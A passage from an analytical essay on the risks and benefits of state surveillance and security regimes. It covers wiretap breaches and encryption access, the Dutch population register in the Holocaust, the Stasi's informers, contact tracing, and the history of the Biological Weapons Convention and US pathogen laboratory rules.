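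The intruders got past the FBI's controls by exploiting the infrastructure of a commercial internet provider's vendor, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The network held data from electronic surveillance and personal information about people under investigation. TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* reports that the surveillance data came from orders that collect numbers and call patterns but not conversations. A foreign service could still use the records to learn whom the FBI was watching. The notice to Congress did not identify a culprit or specify which data the intruders took, and Reid and colleagues reported that any link to Salt Typhoon was unclear.

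In November 2026, CNN reported another breach, of the National Crime Information Center, a database that federal, state and local police share. It was the second such breach in recent months, according to Xinhua's *FBI investigating cyberattack on crime database* (2026), which relayed the report. The database is not a wiretap system, so the breach is not evidence about lawful intercept, but it is relevant to proposals that would give the FBI more secrets to keep.

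The wiretap breach happened inside the government's own network, not in the equipment that CALEA requires of carriers. Any country that conducts wiretaps has to store the results, so repealing the mandate would not remove the risk of a similar breach, though deleting old records would reduce it.

### The argument over encrypted messages

Nine years before Salt Typhoon came to light, fifteen security specialists, including Blaze and several other critics of the Clipper chip, wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2015). The paper gave three main technical reasons against extending wiretap access to encrypted services.

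Guaranteed police access conflicts with good security practice. Many secure services delete the key to each conversation soon afterwards, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. If the police must be able to read those messages later, somebody has to keep the keys, and whoever holds them becomes a target. The researchers pointed to the recent theft of millions of personnel files from the US government as a sign that such a holder might fail to protect them. Access also makes software more complicated, and engineers find it harder to test a feature that has to work in secret. The researchers also asked how a company could grant access to one government and refuse it to a repressive one.

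The Athens case is consistent with the paper's warning about complexity, and the FBI breach with its warning about targets. Susan Landau, who co-wrote the paper, has reported that when the NSA tested CALEA-compliant switches for the Defense Department, it found security problems in every one. That is worrying, but without a similar test of ordinary switches, we can't tell how many of the problems came from the intercept function.

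The best reply comes from Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018), they point out that a messaging company already controls the system that tells each phone who is in a conversation, so under a warrant it could silently add an investigator. The encryption would stay as strong as before, and nobody would have to store master keys. The police could read one suspect's future messages but not everyone's old ones.

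This answers much of *Keys Under Doormats*, which was mainly about stored keys. But the app would have to hide the extra participant, so users could no longer trust its list of who was present. Anyone who took over the company's identity system could then add a hidden listener, much as the intruders in Athens used Ericsson's copying function. Levy and Robinson could fairly respond that such an intruder is already dangerous. The remaining dispute is over how much easier the hidden feature would make the attack, which nobody has measured.

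The benefit is somewhat better documented. According to the US federal courts' *Wiretap Report 2015*, judges authorised 4,148 wiretaps that year, 79 per cent of them mainly for drug offences. By the end of the year, the taps had led to 4,448 arrests and 590 convictions, and the number of convictions was bound to rise as more cases went to trial. The FBI is right that encryption has become a bigger obstacle. In 2015, investigators encountered it in only 13 cases and failed to read it in 11. By 2019, they encountered it in roughly 460 of 3,225 wiretaps, about one in seven, and could not read most of it.

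These figures include arrests that police would have made without CALEA, either through wiretaps, which they already used before 1994, or by other means. The mandate's benefit is the extra cases it makes possible, plus whatever it contributes to foreign intelligence work, which the courts' report leaves out. The harm is as hard to count as it was with the export limits, so any estimate of the net effect should span a very wide range.

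### Britain's order to Apple and the European proposals

Britain has gone furthest in trying to extend access to encrypted data. In January 2025, the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to cloud backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, a feature that encrypts data with keys Apple does not hold. The Washington Post revealed the order and reported that it covered users worldwide. Apple stopped offering the feature to new British customers in February and challenged the order before a tribunal.

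In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October, the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, limited to British users' data. At that point, Apple was still not offering the feature to new customers in Britain.

Apple did not build the access the government wanted, but it can decrypt the backups of British customers who would have used the feature. Police can therefore obtain those backups with an ordinary warrant, and a thief who broke into Apple's systems might read them too. A careful criminal can store his files with another encrypted service, so the order has the same weakness that undermined Clipper. Unlike Clipper, it also took away a protection that ordinary customers could previously choose.

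The European Union has moved more slowly. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that could force messaging services to search for images of child sexual abuse, including in encrypted conversations. A service would probably have to scan messages on the user's phone before encrypting them. In 2023, the European Parliament adopted a position that excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025, the member states agreed on a negotiating position that dropped compulsory scanning but kept voluntary scanning. Parliament and the member states then had to negotiate a final text.

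The Commission is separately pursuing access for criminal investigations. In its June 2025 roadmap, it promised a technology plan on encryption for 2026 and better decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency, from 2030. Tools that break into a seized phone don't require a backdoor in every phone, but they give the police a reason to keep quiet about flaws that manufacturers could otherwise fix.

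### Mandate, design or upkeep

Poor upkeep was the main cause of the break-ins at American carriers. The hackers used flaws that the carriers could have fixed, and most of the people affected had call records stolen that the carriers would have held even without CALEA. Salt Typhoon could still have entered the networks if Congress had repealed the law a few years earlier.

The mandate probably made the consequences worse, because it ensured that every carrier had a tapping function for an intruder to look for and made large-scale surveillance easier. How much worse depends mainly on whether the hackers used the taps, which American officials should be able to say without revealing any current investigation.

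Design mattered most in the Athens wiretapping. Ericsson's upgrade added a hidden function for copying calls to switches whose owner had no program to supervise it. A manufacturer can leave the function out unless the carrier needs it. Prevelakis and Spinellis also suggest monitoring from a separate computer, so that someone who controls the switch can't alter the evidence. Neither change would stop the police from wiretapping lawfully.

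However, if legislators require every carrier in a large country to maintain a sensitive system for decades, some carriers will predictably maintain it badly, and legislators should count the expected harm against the law. CALEA would be easier to defend if it included enforceable security duties like those the FCC briefly tried to impose.

The case for extending a wiretap mandate to end-to-end encrypted messages is weaker than the case for keeping it on telephone networks. Ordinary calls already cross a carrier's switches unencrypted, so an intruder who reaches the switches could listen to them with or without CALEA. The company running an encrypted messaging service cannot read its customers' messages, and an intruder in its servers usually can't either. A mandate would remove that protection, and the safety of the messages, like the safety of calls, would then depend on how well the company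 maintained its systems.

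## Watching a population: the Dutch register and the East German Stasi

When a hostile government takes control of a state, it can get the population register too, without having to break in as spies did with the telephone networks. Bostrom's turnkey totalitarianism is the extreme form of this risk. The best-known real case is the Dutch register, which the Germans took over in May 1940.

### A register "from cradle to grave"

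Dutch municipalities had long kept lists of their residents. In the years before the war, H. W. Methorst, who directed the national statistics office, set out to turn these lists into a single modern system. DataEthics' *Population Improvement 2.0* describes his interest in using statistics to plan and "improve" the population, and credits a civil servant, Jacobus Lentz, with adding a personal index card for each resident. The cards also recorded religion. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) recounts that Methorst reported in 1938 that the new system would follow everyone "from cradle to grave", simplify local administration and help social research.

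Lentz had also designed an identity card, but the Dutch government rejected it shortly before the invasion because it treated ordinary citizens as suspects. The occupiers made the card compulsory in 1941. It carried a photograph and a fingerprint, and forgers found it very hard to copy.

The Nazis defined Jews by their grandparents, whom the register didn't record, so in January 1941 the German commissioner, Arthur Seyss-Inquart, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Hardly anybody seems to have refused, according to *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006). Many people may have seen little point in refusing, since the town hall already had their religion on file. In all, 160,820 people registered, and the Nazis classed 140,001 of them as Jews.

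Municipal clerks copied the answers into the population register and sent the forms to a national inspectorate, which Lentz now headed. His staff used them to make two card catalogues of Jews, one for the German office that chose whom to deport. The work took months, even with 25 typists from the Jewish Council, the body through which the Germans passed orders to Jews. The German security police did not wait and demanded lists directly from the municipalities in 1941 and 1942. Trains to the death camps began leaving the Westerbork transit camp in July 1942. The Germans deported about 107,000 Jews from the Netherlands, and about 5,200 of them survived, according to Consider the Source NY's *Netherlands During Holocaust*.

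The Dutch resistance tried to destroy the records because forged identity cards were of limited use while officials could compare them with the original entries. On 27 March 1943, eight months after the deportation trains started running, a group that included the artist Willem Arondeus and the sculptor Gerrit van der Veen entered the Amsterdam registry dressed as policemen. They sedated the guards and set off explosives, and sympathetic firemen then soaked many of the papers that had not burned. The attack destroyed only about 15 per cent of the records, and the Germans shot twelve people for it.

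### How much did the register explain?

A far larger share of Jews died in the Netherlands than in Belgium or France.

| Country | Jewish population | Share killed | Occupation government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 73% | German civilian administration with strong SS influence |
| Belgium | 66,000 | 40% | German military administration |
| France | 320,000 | 25% | German military administration and the Vichy government |

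Seltzer and Anderson, a statistician and a historian, argue that the registration systems and identity cards played an important part in this. They point out that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that many refugees had avoided registration.

Croes, a researcher at the Dutch justice ministry, disagrees about the register's importance. He and Peter Tammes matched wartime lists of Jewish residents against a memorial book of the dead to calculate survival rates for 306 municipalities. The rates varied widely, although officials had registered Jews in the same way everywhere. In Winterswijk, 19 per cent of 260 Jews survived, but in the neighbouring town of Aalten 59 per cent of 78 did. In Amsterdam 25 per cent survived, and in Enschede 52 per cent did. Later work is consistent with this. *Surviving the holocaust* (Tammes,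 2017) confirms that about three-quarters of Amsterdam's Jews were killed, and NL Times reports a study of five Groningen municipalities in which only 111 of 1,142 Jewish residents survived.

This refutes the idea that registration sealed a person's fate. The register may still have mattered, because a cause that is the same in every town can raise deaths in all of them without explaining the differences between them. Croes accepts that registration could make persecution easier. His data also challenge the argument about refugees, since German Jews outside Amsterdam were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews. However, his lists contain only people who registered, so they can't show what happened to those who didn't.

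Croes suspects that the ferocity of the hunt for Jews in hiding mattered more. In Amsterdam, a group of 54 Dutch Nazis who worked for bounties caught about 8,370 Jews, though not all of them had been hiding. The police bureau in Maastricht, which covered the province of Limburg, made few such arrests. About 10 per cent of the Jews who hid in Limburg were caught, roughly a third of the Amsterdam rate, according to JTA's *In eye of Nazi storm, Dutch Jews found unlikely refuge* (2014). Survival was also lower where more local policemen were pro-German. Half of the Jews in the province of Utrecht survived; Dutch detectives there were loosely supervised and let many Jews go, sometimes for money.

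But the hunt for Jews in hiding explains little of the gap in survival between the Netherlands and Belgium, if Croes's own estimates are roughly right. At least 28,000 Jews hid in the Netherlands, and their pursuers caught at least 12,000 of them, or 43 per cent. In Belgium, about 30,000 hid and the Germans caught at most 8,240, or 27 per cent. If the Dutch rate had been as low as the Belgian one, about 4,300 more people would have lived. That is 3 per cent of the Jews in the Netherlands, while the gap in survival is 33 percentage points. Most of the gap arose because only about 20 per cent of Jews in the Netherlands went into hiding, compared with about 45 per cent in Belgium.

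The register and the identity card may help to explain why so few Jews hid. A Jew whose card was stamped with a J could not safely travel on it, and a forged card might not pass a check. But there are other possible reasons. In Belgium, violent early round-ups showed Jews that they needed to hide, while in the Netherlands the Germans relied more on deception and temporary exemptions. Belgian Jews had their own resistance organisation, and the main Dutch networks formed only in about May 1943. The Netherlands also had few forests and no border with a friendly country. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes, and it is doubtful that anyone can with only three countries to compare.

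Without the register, the Germans would still have had lists. They ordered Jews to register in Belgium and France as well, and most did. In July 1942, the Paris police set out with about 27,000 names and arrested about 13,000 people, because many of the others had been warned and left home. So a newly made list can be deadly too, but it is less complete than a system that already tracks every change of address, and easier to escape. The Dutch register probably increased the number of deaths, but no one knows by how much.

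The Dutch could have avoided at least one danger, recording religion, without giving up much. After the war, they removed religion from both the register and the census.

### When the law changes

Seltzer and Anderson also document cases in which governments abused their own countries' population data, so the risk shown by the Dutch case is not limited to countries that might be invaded. Rwanda's register, which dated from Belgian colonial rule, recorded whether each person was Hutu or Tutsi, and the organisers of the 1994 genocide used it to plan killings.

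In the United States, fear led the existing government to use census data against a minority. The law had promised that census answers would stay confidential. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Census Bureau gave the army maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, and sent a senior expert to help remove them to internment camps. The maps contained no names, but they showed soldiers where to look. Congress then suspended the confidentiality rule for the duration of the war. In 2007, the same two researchers published evidence that the bureau had also given the Secret Service the names of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

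They conclude that ideology mattered less among the officials involved than professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism, and Lentz is their Dutch example. If they are right, screening out extremists would not be enough to make a register safe, because an official who just likes complete records may give a persecutor the information he needs.

### The databases left in Afghanistan

The Taliban inherited several modern databases when they took Kabul in August 2021. One was the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, which held about half a million records on soldiers and police officers, according to MIT Technology Review. The United States had funded the system to stop commanders from collecting wages for soldiers who did not exist. Each record had at least 40 fields, including the names of a recruit's relatives and the elders who had vouched for him. A person who had worked on the system told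 the magazine that he knew of no rule for deleting records, even if the Taliban took over. The interior ministry had a separate collection of fingerprints, iris scans and photographs, and the government held biometric data for its electronic identity cards.

American forces kept their main biometric database in the United States, but their handheld scanners could also store records. The Intercept reported that the Taliban had seized some of these scanners. Researchers from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, bought several such scanners online and showed in 2022 that they were badly protected. One still held the unencrypted names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq.

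There is much less evidence of how the Taliban have used such data. In 2016 and 2017, journalists reported that fighters were stopping buses and using fingerprint scanners to pick out members of the security forces, some of whom they killed. After the takeover, a Taliban commander boasted that his unit was using American scanners and a biometric database to find people who had worked with foreign forces, but nobody has independently confirmed this. Human Rights Watch said in 2022 that the Taliban might have used the systems against opponents.

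By mid-2023, the United Nations mission in Afghanistan had recorded at least 218 extrajudicial killings of former officials and members of the security forces. Human Rights Watch found that the Taliban had used ordinary employment records to identify people for arrest and execution. They could also ask neighbours or question soldiers who surrendered. No public evidence shows how many victims they found through biometrics, so the fear that biometric data led to mass killing is well founded but unproven.

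A British official review in 2025 examined a different data set, a leaked list of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. It concluded that the leak probably added little to the danger, partly because the Taliban had already inherited so much information from the former government. This finding suited the British government, which had leaked the list. If it is correct, the files left in Kabul were extensive enough to make a further leak almost redundant.

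### Informers on both sides of a border

Surveillance can also do harm even if the files stay with the people who made them. The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, had about 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s, or 0.84 per cent of the population, as well as 85,000 regular employees. The informers were ordinary people who kept their jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. Someone could lose a university place or a promotion because of an unfavourable report.

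Historians have long argued that the Stasi's informers damaged East Germans' trust in one another. This is hard to test by comparing places with many and few informers, because the Stasi may have recruited more of them where people were already discontented. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) addresses this problem by using differences between the Stasi's district offices. East Germany's central government made nearly all policy, and its districts carried out orders. But the Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how to watch their territory, and some recruited far more informers than others.

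The economists therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. To exclude anything peculiar to a single county, they used only the part of each county's informer density that they could predict from the other counties in its district. Using a survey that began interviewing East Germans in June 1990, they assigned people to the county where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell and followed them until 2010, including those who moved.

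The average county had about 38 operative informers, those who did the actual spying, per 10,000 people. The table shows the estimated effect of adding one standard deviation, or about 14 informers per 10,000 people.

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Reciprocal behaviour | 0.18 standard deviations lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
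| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower, or about 5% |

The effect on trust is small for any one person, but the economic effects are considerable. People from more heavily watched counties also had about 0.28 fewer years of education. The political effects appeared immediately after reunification, before most people could have read their Stasi files, and the effects on income and unemployment appeared by the mid-1990s. The published version, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021), also reports persistently lower trust in other people and institutions.

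### How far to believe the estimates

The method assumes that counties on either side of a border were alike in every relevant respect except the number of informers. Lichter and colleagues offer good evidence for this. Neighbouring counties did not differ significantly in population, industry or the strength of the 1953 uprising against the regime, and accounting for political arrests or ruling-party membership barely changes the results.

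Their test for older differences is less reassuring. They found no statistically significant gaps in voting, religion or employment in the 1920s and 1930s, but the margins of error were so wide that the test could easily have missed a difference as large as the estimated effect on trust.

The raw data also point in the opposite direction: people in counties with more informers trusted strangers slightly more. The relationship becomes clearly negative only when the economists compare neighbours across a border and adjust for other county characteristics. They suggest that the Stasi concentrated on prosperous, sociable places, which would explain the difference. Still, the finding on trust depends on the statistical model. The results for income, voting and political interest depend on it less, because those correlations were in the expected direction even in the raw data.

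The analysis also covered only 14 districts. If a few district leaders who recruited many informers were also harsh or incompetent in other ways, the damage they did could be mistaken for an effect of the informers. The economists reply that districts could not make their own policy. They also used statistical tests designed for small numbers of groups, and most of the findings held up, although the one on self-employment became doubtful.

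It is less certain that lost trust caused the economic harm. Among people who answered all the relevant questions, controlling for trust and political involvement removed most of the effect on education but only about a quarter of the effect on income. The effect on education might partly reflect the regime keeping some people out of university directly, but it was, if anything, larger for younger people, who had more chance to study after 1990. An early version, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), reported that surveillance also caused more people to leave, but the 2019 version finds no significant effect on whether people left their county.

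Lichter and colleagues calculate that the Stasi could account for up to about half of the economic gap between East and West Germany. This figure is much more speculative than the other results because it extends the estimates to a county with no informers, and no such county existed. The border comparison also can't detect harm that the Stasi did equally everywhere, such as a general fear of speaking openly, so the true total could be larger or smaller.

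### Does surveillance make a society unstable?

Dirk Helbing, who studies complex systems at ETH Zurich, argues more broadly in *Qualified Trust, not Surveillance, is the Basis of a Stable Society* (2013) that societies based on surveillance and punishment can't last, because people who feel controlled become angry and the economy suffers. A companion essay, *From Technology-Driven Society to Socially Oriented Technology* (2013), adds that people who can't trust their phones will start to act like secret agents, encrypting everything and laying false trails. This would protect them but might also help criminals hide among them.

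Neither essay offers data. The East German study supports the claim about the economy and, to some extent, the claim about trust, but it doesn't test whether surveillance makes a state less stable. East Germany lasted forty years and collapsed after the Soviet Union stopped propping up its allies. The Stasi could not prevent the collapse, but its informers may have postponed it by breaking up opposition groups early. North Korea has watched its people at least as closely for longer, and it has not collapsed. The German evidence suggests that a watched society can remain outwardly stable while its people become less willing to cooperate, which could matter a great deal in an emergency that requires them to.

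Helbing's alternative is "qualified trust", built partly on reputation systems like those that rate online sellers. But these systems must record what people do. His proposal for "mechanisms of forgetting" is more promising, because it would limit what a later owner of the records could learn.

It is also unclear how well the Stasi results apply to electronic monitoring, because a camera or a database does not give anyone reason to suspect a friend. Lichter and colleagues think modern methods may do less damage to trust between people, though perhaps as much to trust in institutions, and that the effects could be different in a democracy. The effects they measured in East Germany were smaller among people born after 1973, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

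### What monitoring disease can achieve

States also use registers to protect people. A health service that knows where every child lives can contact the parents of children who have missed a vaccine. In 2020, Togo used its voter register to check claims for emergency pandemic payments, and paid hundreds of thousands of informal workers through their mobile phones.

An accident in England gives an unusually good measure of what monitoring can do. In late September 2020, health officials were using an old spreadsheet format with a limited number of rows, which cut off the records of 15,841 people who had tested positive for Covid-19, about a fifth of the cases at the time. These people received their test results, but for several days no one traced the people they had met. Some areas lost many more cases than others, essentially by chance.

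The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber compared these areas in *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021). They estimated that, relative to the missed cases, timely tracing was associated with 63 per cent fewer new infections and 66 per cent fewer deaths over the next six weeks. An earlier version of their paper estimated that the error led to more than 125,000 additional infections and 1,500 additional deaths. The missing cases also made the published figures too low, so people in the affected areas may have taken fewer precautions, which could explain part of the effect. A parliamentary committee later found no clear evidence that the tracing programme as a whole, budgeted at £37 billion over two years, had measurably affected the pandemic. Both findings could be true, since a programme can help with each case it handles in time and still reach too few people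 to stop an epidemic.

Contact tracing differs most obviously from the Stasi in its purpose, because East German informers were supposed to frighten people out of opposing the government. But purpose does not distinguish contact tracing from the pre-war Dutch register, which officials created for administration and research.

Contact tracers have to identify people, because they can't call an anonymous patient. They don't need to know anyone's religion or ethnicity, though, and a list of contacts is useful for only a few weeks. Some disease monitoring needs no names. When laboratories found poliovirus in London's sewage in 2022, the health service offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine, without finding out who was infected.

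Even the English programme kept more than it needed. Public Health England at first planned to keep patients' records for 20 years, but reduced this to eight after criticism. In October 2020, the health department agreed to let the police check whether a particular person had been told to isolate. Doctors' representatives warned that this could deter people from taking a test. If it did, the programme would have lost some of the information it depended on.

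Deleting every copy of a record early is the most dependable protection against whoever might control the records later, though it would have done little for people the Stasi was watching. In 1946, the Dutch government told municipalities to hand over population cards marked with a J so that it could destroy them. But many town halls had kept copies of the lists they had made for the German police, and some sixty years later Croes and Tammes could still use those lists to find out who had survived.

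## Dangerous pathogens: a treaty without inspections and rules for laboratories

Governments try to stop people from spreading disease deliberately or letting it escape from a laboratory. An international treaty forbids states to make biological weapons but gives nobody the power to check whether they comply. National rules control who may keep and study the most dangerous germs. Critics say that the treaty disarmed only the countries that obeyed it, and that the laboratory rules hold back scientists who develop vaccines and treatments.

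### A ban based on good faith

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also bans equipment for delivering them as weapons. Members had to destroy any stocks they held, but they may keep dangerous germs for vaccines and other protective research. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned the use of such weapons in war. The convention took effect in 1975 and has 189 members, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026).

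The treaty's members exchange yearly declarations about their biological work, but no inspectors check them. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The negotiators left out inspections partly because the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors on its territory. Inspectors also seemed unlikely to prove much, since a factory can make vaccines and weapons with similar equipment. The United States did not insist on inspections, because even a treaty that bound the Soviet Union loosely seemed to require no further concessions from the Americans. President Nixon had already ended the American weapons programme in 1969 because his advisers thought germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Bill Joy later took Nixon's decision as his model for relinquishment.

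### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded the weapons programme it had run since the 1920s. In 1973, its leaders approved a large new effort based on genetic engineering and soon set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head until he left for the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak.

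Soviet scientists had told the leadership that the country was falling behind in genetics, and many officials did not believe the Americans had stopped working on biological weapons. American intelligence may have encouraged this mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, has described an FBI deception operation that fed Moscow false reports that the work was continuing. Inspections of American laboratories could have corrected that belief, so the Soviet Union may also have lost by refusing them.

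On 2 April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died, and Alibek later said he had seen a figure of over 100. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records.

The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, found the meat story plausible for years. In 1992, Boris Yeltsin, who had been Sverdlovsk's Communist Party chief at the time of the accident, admitted that the military was responsible. Two local pathologists had secretly kept tissue from the victims, and it showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson took a team to the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the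 day of the release. Farm animals had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Defectors revealed the rest of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989, and the British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with Pasechnik's account. In January 1991, British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The hosts hid what they could, but the visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive. Yeltsin ordered an end to it in April 1992. But Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign visitors, and the US government has said since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme.

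### Did the treaty leave anyone less safe?

People have drawn two opposite lessons from this history. The first is that a ban disarms only those who obey it, which is the problem of selective compliance. The second is that the ban failed because nobody could check compliance, so laboratories and factories should be monitored more.

The convention disarmed the West less than the first lesson suggests. The United States had renounced its biological weapons more than two years before signing, and Britain had ended its offensive programme in the 1950s. Both could still develop vaccines and protective equipment, and both had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Without the treaty, the Soviet Union would probably still have had a large programme, and the United States would probably still have had none.

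The treaty could still have done harm by making Western governments complacent. They devoted little effort to biological defence in the 1970s, though Nixon's decision might have caused this by itself. A ban also makes a secret weapon more valuable to a country that cheats, because its opponents have none and do not expect to face one. Some Soviet planners may have reasoned this way, but rivalry and the new genetics are enough to explain the expansion.

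The benefits are also uncertain. Richard Guthrie, who reports from the convention's meetings, argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared, and that the convention played a major part in this. It may have, but generals also had military reasons to avoid weapons that act slowly and can infect their own troops. The treaty also failed to stop South Africa, which ran a secret programme in the 1980s as a full member, and Iraq, which ran one in the same decade after signing but before ratifying.

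There is better evidence that the treaty helped once the Soviet programme came to light. Without the treaty, the programme would have been legal, and the British and American governments would have had much weaker grounds for demanding that Gorbachev close it. The treaty also made the programme a violation that Russia's leaders could admit to. On balance, the treaty probably left no country less safe than it would have been without one, though the Soviet Union's neighbours and its own citizens were much less safe than the treaty's terms implied.

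The second lesson relies on a comparison between the convention and a treaty with inspections. Such a treaty would have been better, but Moscow would not have signed it in 1972, so the realistic alternatives were no treaty or a similarly weak one. It is also unclear how quickly inspections would have exposed the cheating. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had far more access to Iraq than any ordinary treaty would allow, but they still needed four years to make the government admit that it had produced biological weapons. The visits to Biopreparat were more encouraging, but Pasechnik had told the visitors what to look for. Inspectors of nuclear plants have an easier job because they can measure uranium and plutonium.

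### Verification talks in 2026

In the 1990s, the treaty's members began negotiating a legally binding protocol that would have added declarations and visits to declared sites. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its officials said that visits would not catch determined cheats but could expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. This is a version of the argument that monitoring creates new points of attack, made by a government about its own facilities. A state that learned which germs American vaccines could not stop would know which ones to use as weapons. But limits on what visitors may see can protect much of this information, and without visits it is harder for an honest country to show that its secret biodefence work is only defensive.

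That problem became visible again in April 2026, when Dmitri Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and its allies of breaking the convention through a network of more than 300 laboratories in Asia, Africa and Europe. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that he offered no documented evidence. Trusted inspectors could have visited some of the laboratories and published what they found, but the convention has none, so people who distrust Washington can go on believing the charge.

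In 2022, members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, and verification is on its agenda. The group has 60 working days over four years and decides by consensus, so one country can block any decision. Guthrie reports that most delegations broadly support the draft report, while Iran and Russia have objected in recent sessions and the United States has raised questions about the words "legally-binding". According to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025), Russian objections reduced the members' annual meeting in December 2025 to a single day of procedural business. At a side event that day, the United States discussed its own proposal to use AI in verification, though many details were unresolved.

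By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They are further from a deal than that figure suggests, because any country can still withdraw its consent to individual paragraphs if the whole document fails, and the remaining disputes include some of the hardest. Delegates have five working days left, from 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

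More than fifty years after the treaty was signed, members are still negotiating over verification, and even an agreement in December would not create an inspectorate. The verification paragraphs mostly set out what a further group would discuss, and a conference in 2027 would have to consider the report.

### The anthrax letters and the select agent rules

The convention binds states, which are responsible for controlling the people and laboratories within their borders. In 1995, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by post from a supplier of laboratory cultures. He had sent the supplier a false letterhead, but owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors convicted him of wire fraud. In *Pathogen Security* (2015), Stephen Morse describes how this case led to the first American controls, which from 1997 required laboratories to register with the Centers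 for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) before sending or receiving certain germs and toxins, known as select agents. Morse, a CDC scientist, co-chaired the committee that designed the controls, so he is well informed but not neutral.

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the strain in the letters, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete, because laboratories that had not sent or received anthrax since 1997 did not have to register.

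Congress closed this gap in 2001 and 2002. Laboratories now had to register simply to possess a select agent, and everyone with access had to pass a government security check. The law barred several groups, including convicted felons and most citizens of countries the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. Laboratories had to secure their buildings, record their stocks and admit inspectors. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported an official forecast that the rules would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year.

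By the end of 2012, just over 400 facilities had registered. The forecast may have been too high, but some laboratories also gave up their samples to avoid registering. Microbiologist Arturo Casadevall and infectious disease specialist David Relman suggested that curators had destroyed many collections of microbes. They warned in *Microbial threat lists* (Casadevall and Relman, 2010) that the rules might have the "paradoxical effect" of increasing society's vulnerability to biological attacks and natural epidemics.

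Casadevall and Relman accept that restricting access makes sense for a virus such as smallpox, which no longer circulates. They think it is much less useful for the many listed germs that a person with some training could find in nature. Morse grants this point but says nobody has good data on the lost collections. The CDC tried to transfer unwanted collections elsewhere, and some might have disappeared anyway for lack of money.

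### What happened to research on anthrax and Ebola

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) looked for this harm in published research. They counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, leaving out those that the rules would not affect, such as review articles. They also traced who had written the papers and which institutions had worked together. They used two databases of federal funding to calculate how many papers were published per million dollars. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

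The simplest version of the critics' prediction was wrong. The number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose after 2002, new scientists entered the field, and more institutions took part. But each paper cost far more. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Subject of research | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
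|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues summarised the effect as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research, but that figure does not subtract the rise in unregulated research. If, without the rules, costs would have risen as much as they did for *Klebsiella*, which was unregulated, then the rules multiplied the cost of an anthrax paper by about 3.7 and the cost of an Ebola paper by about 1.5.

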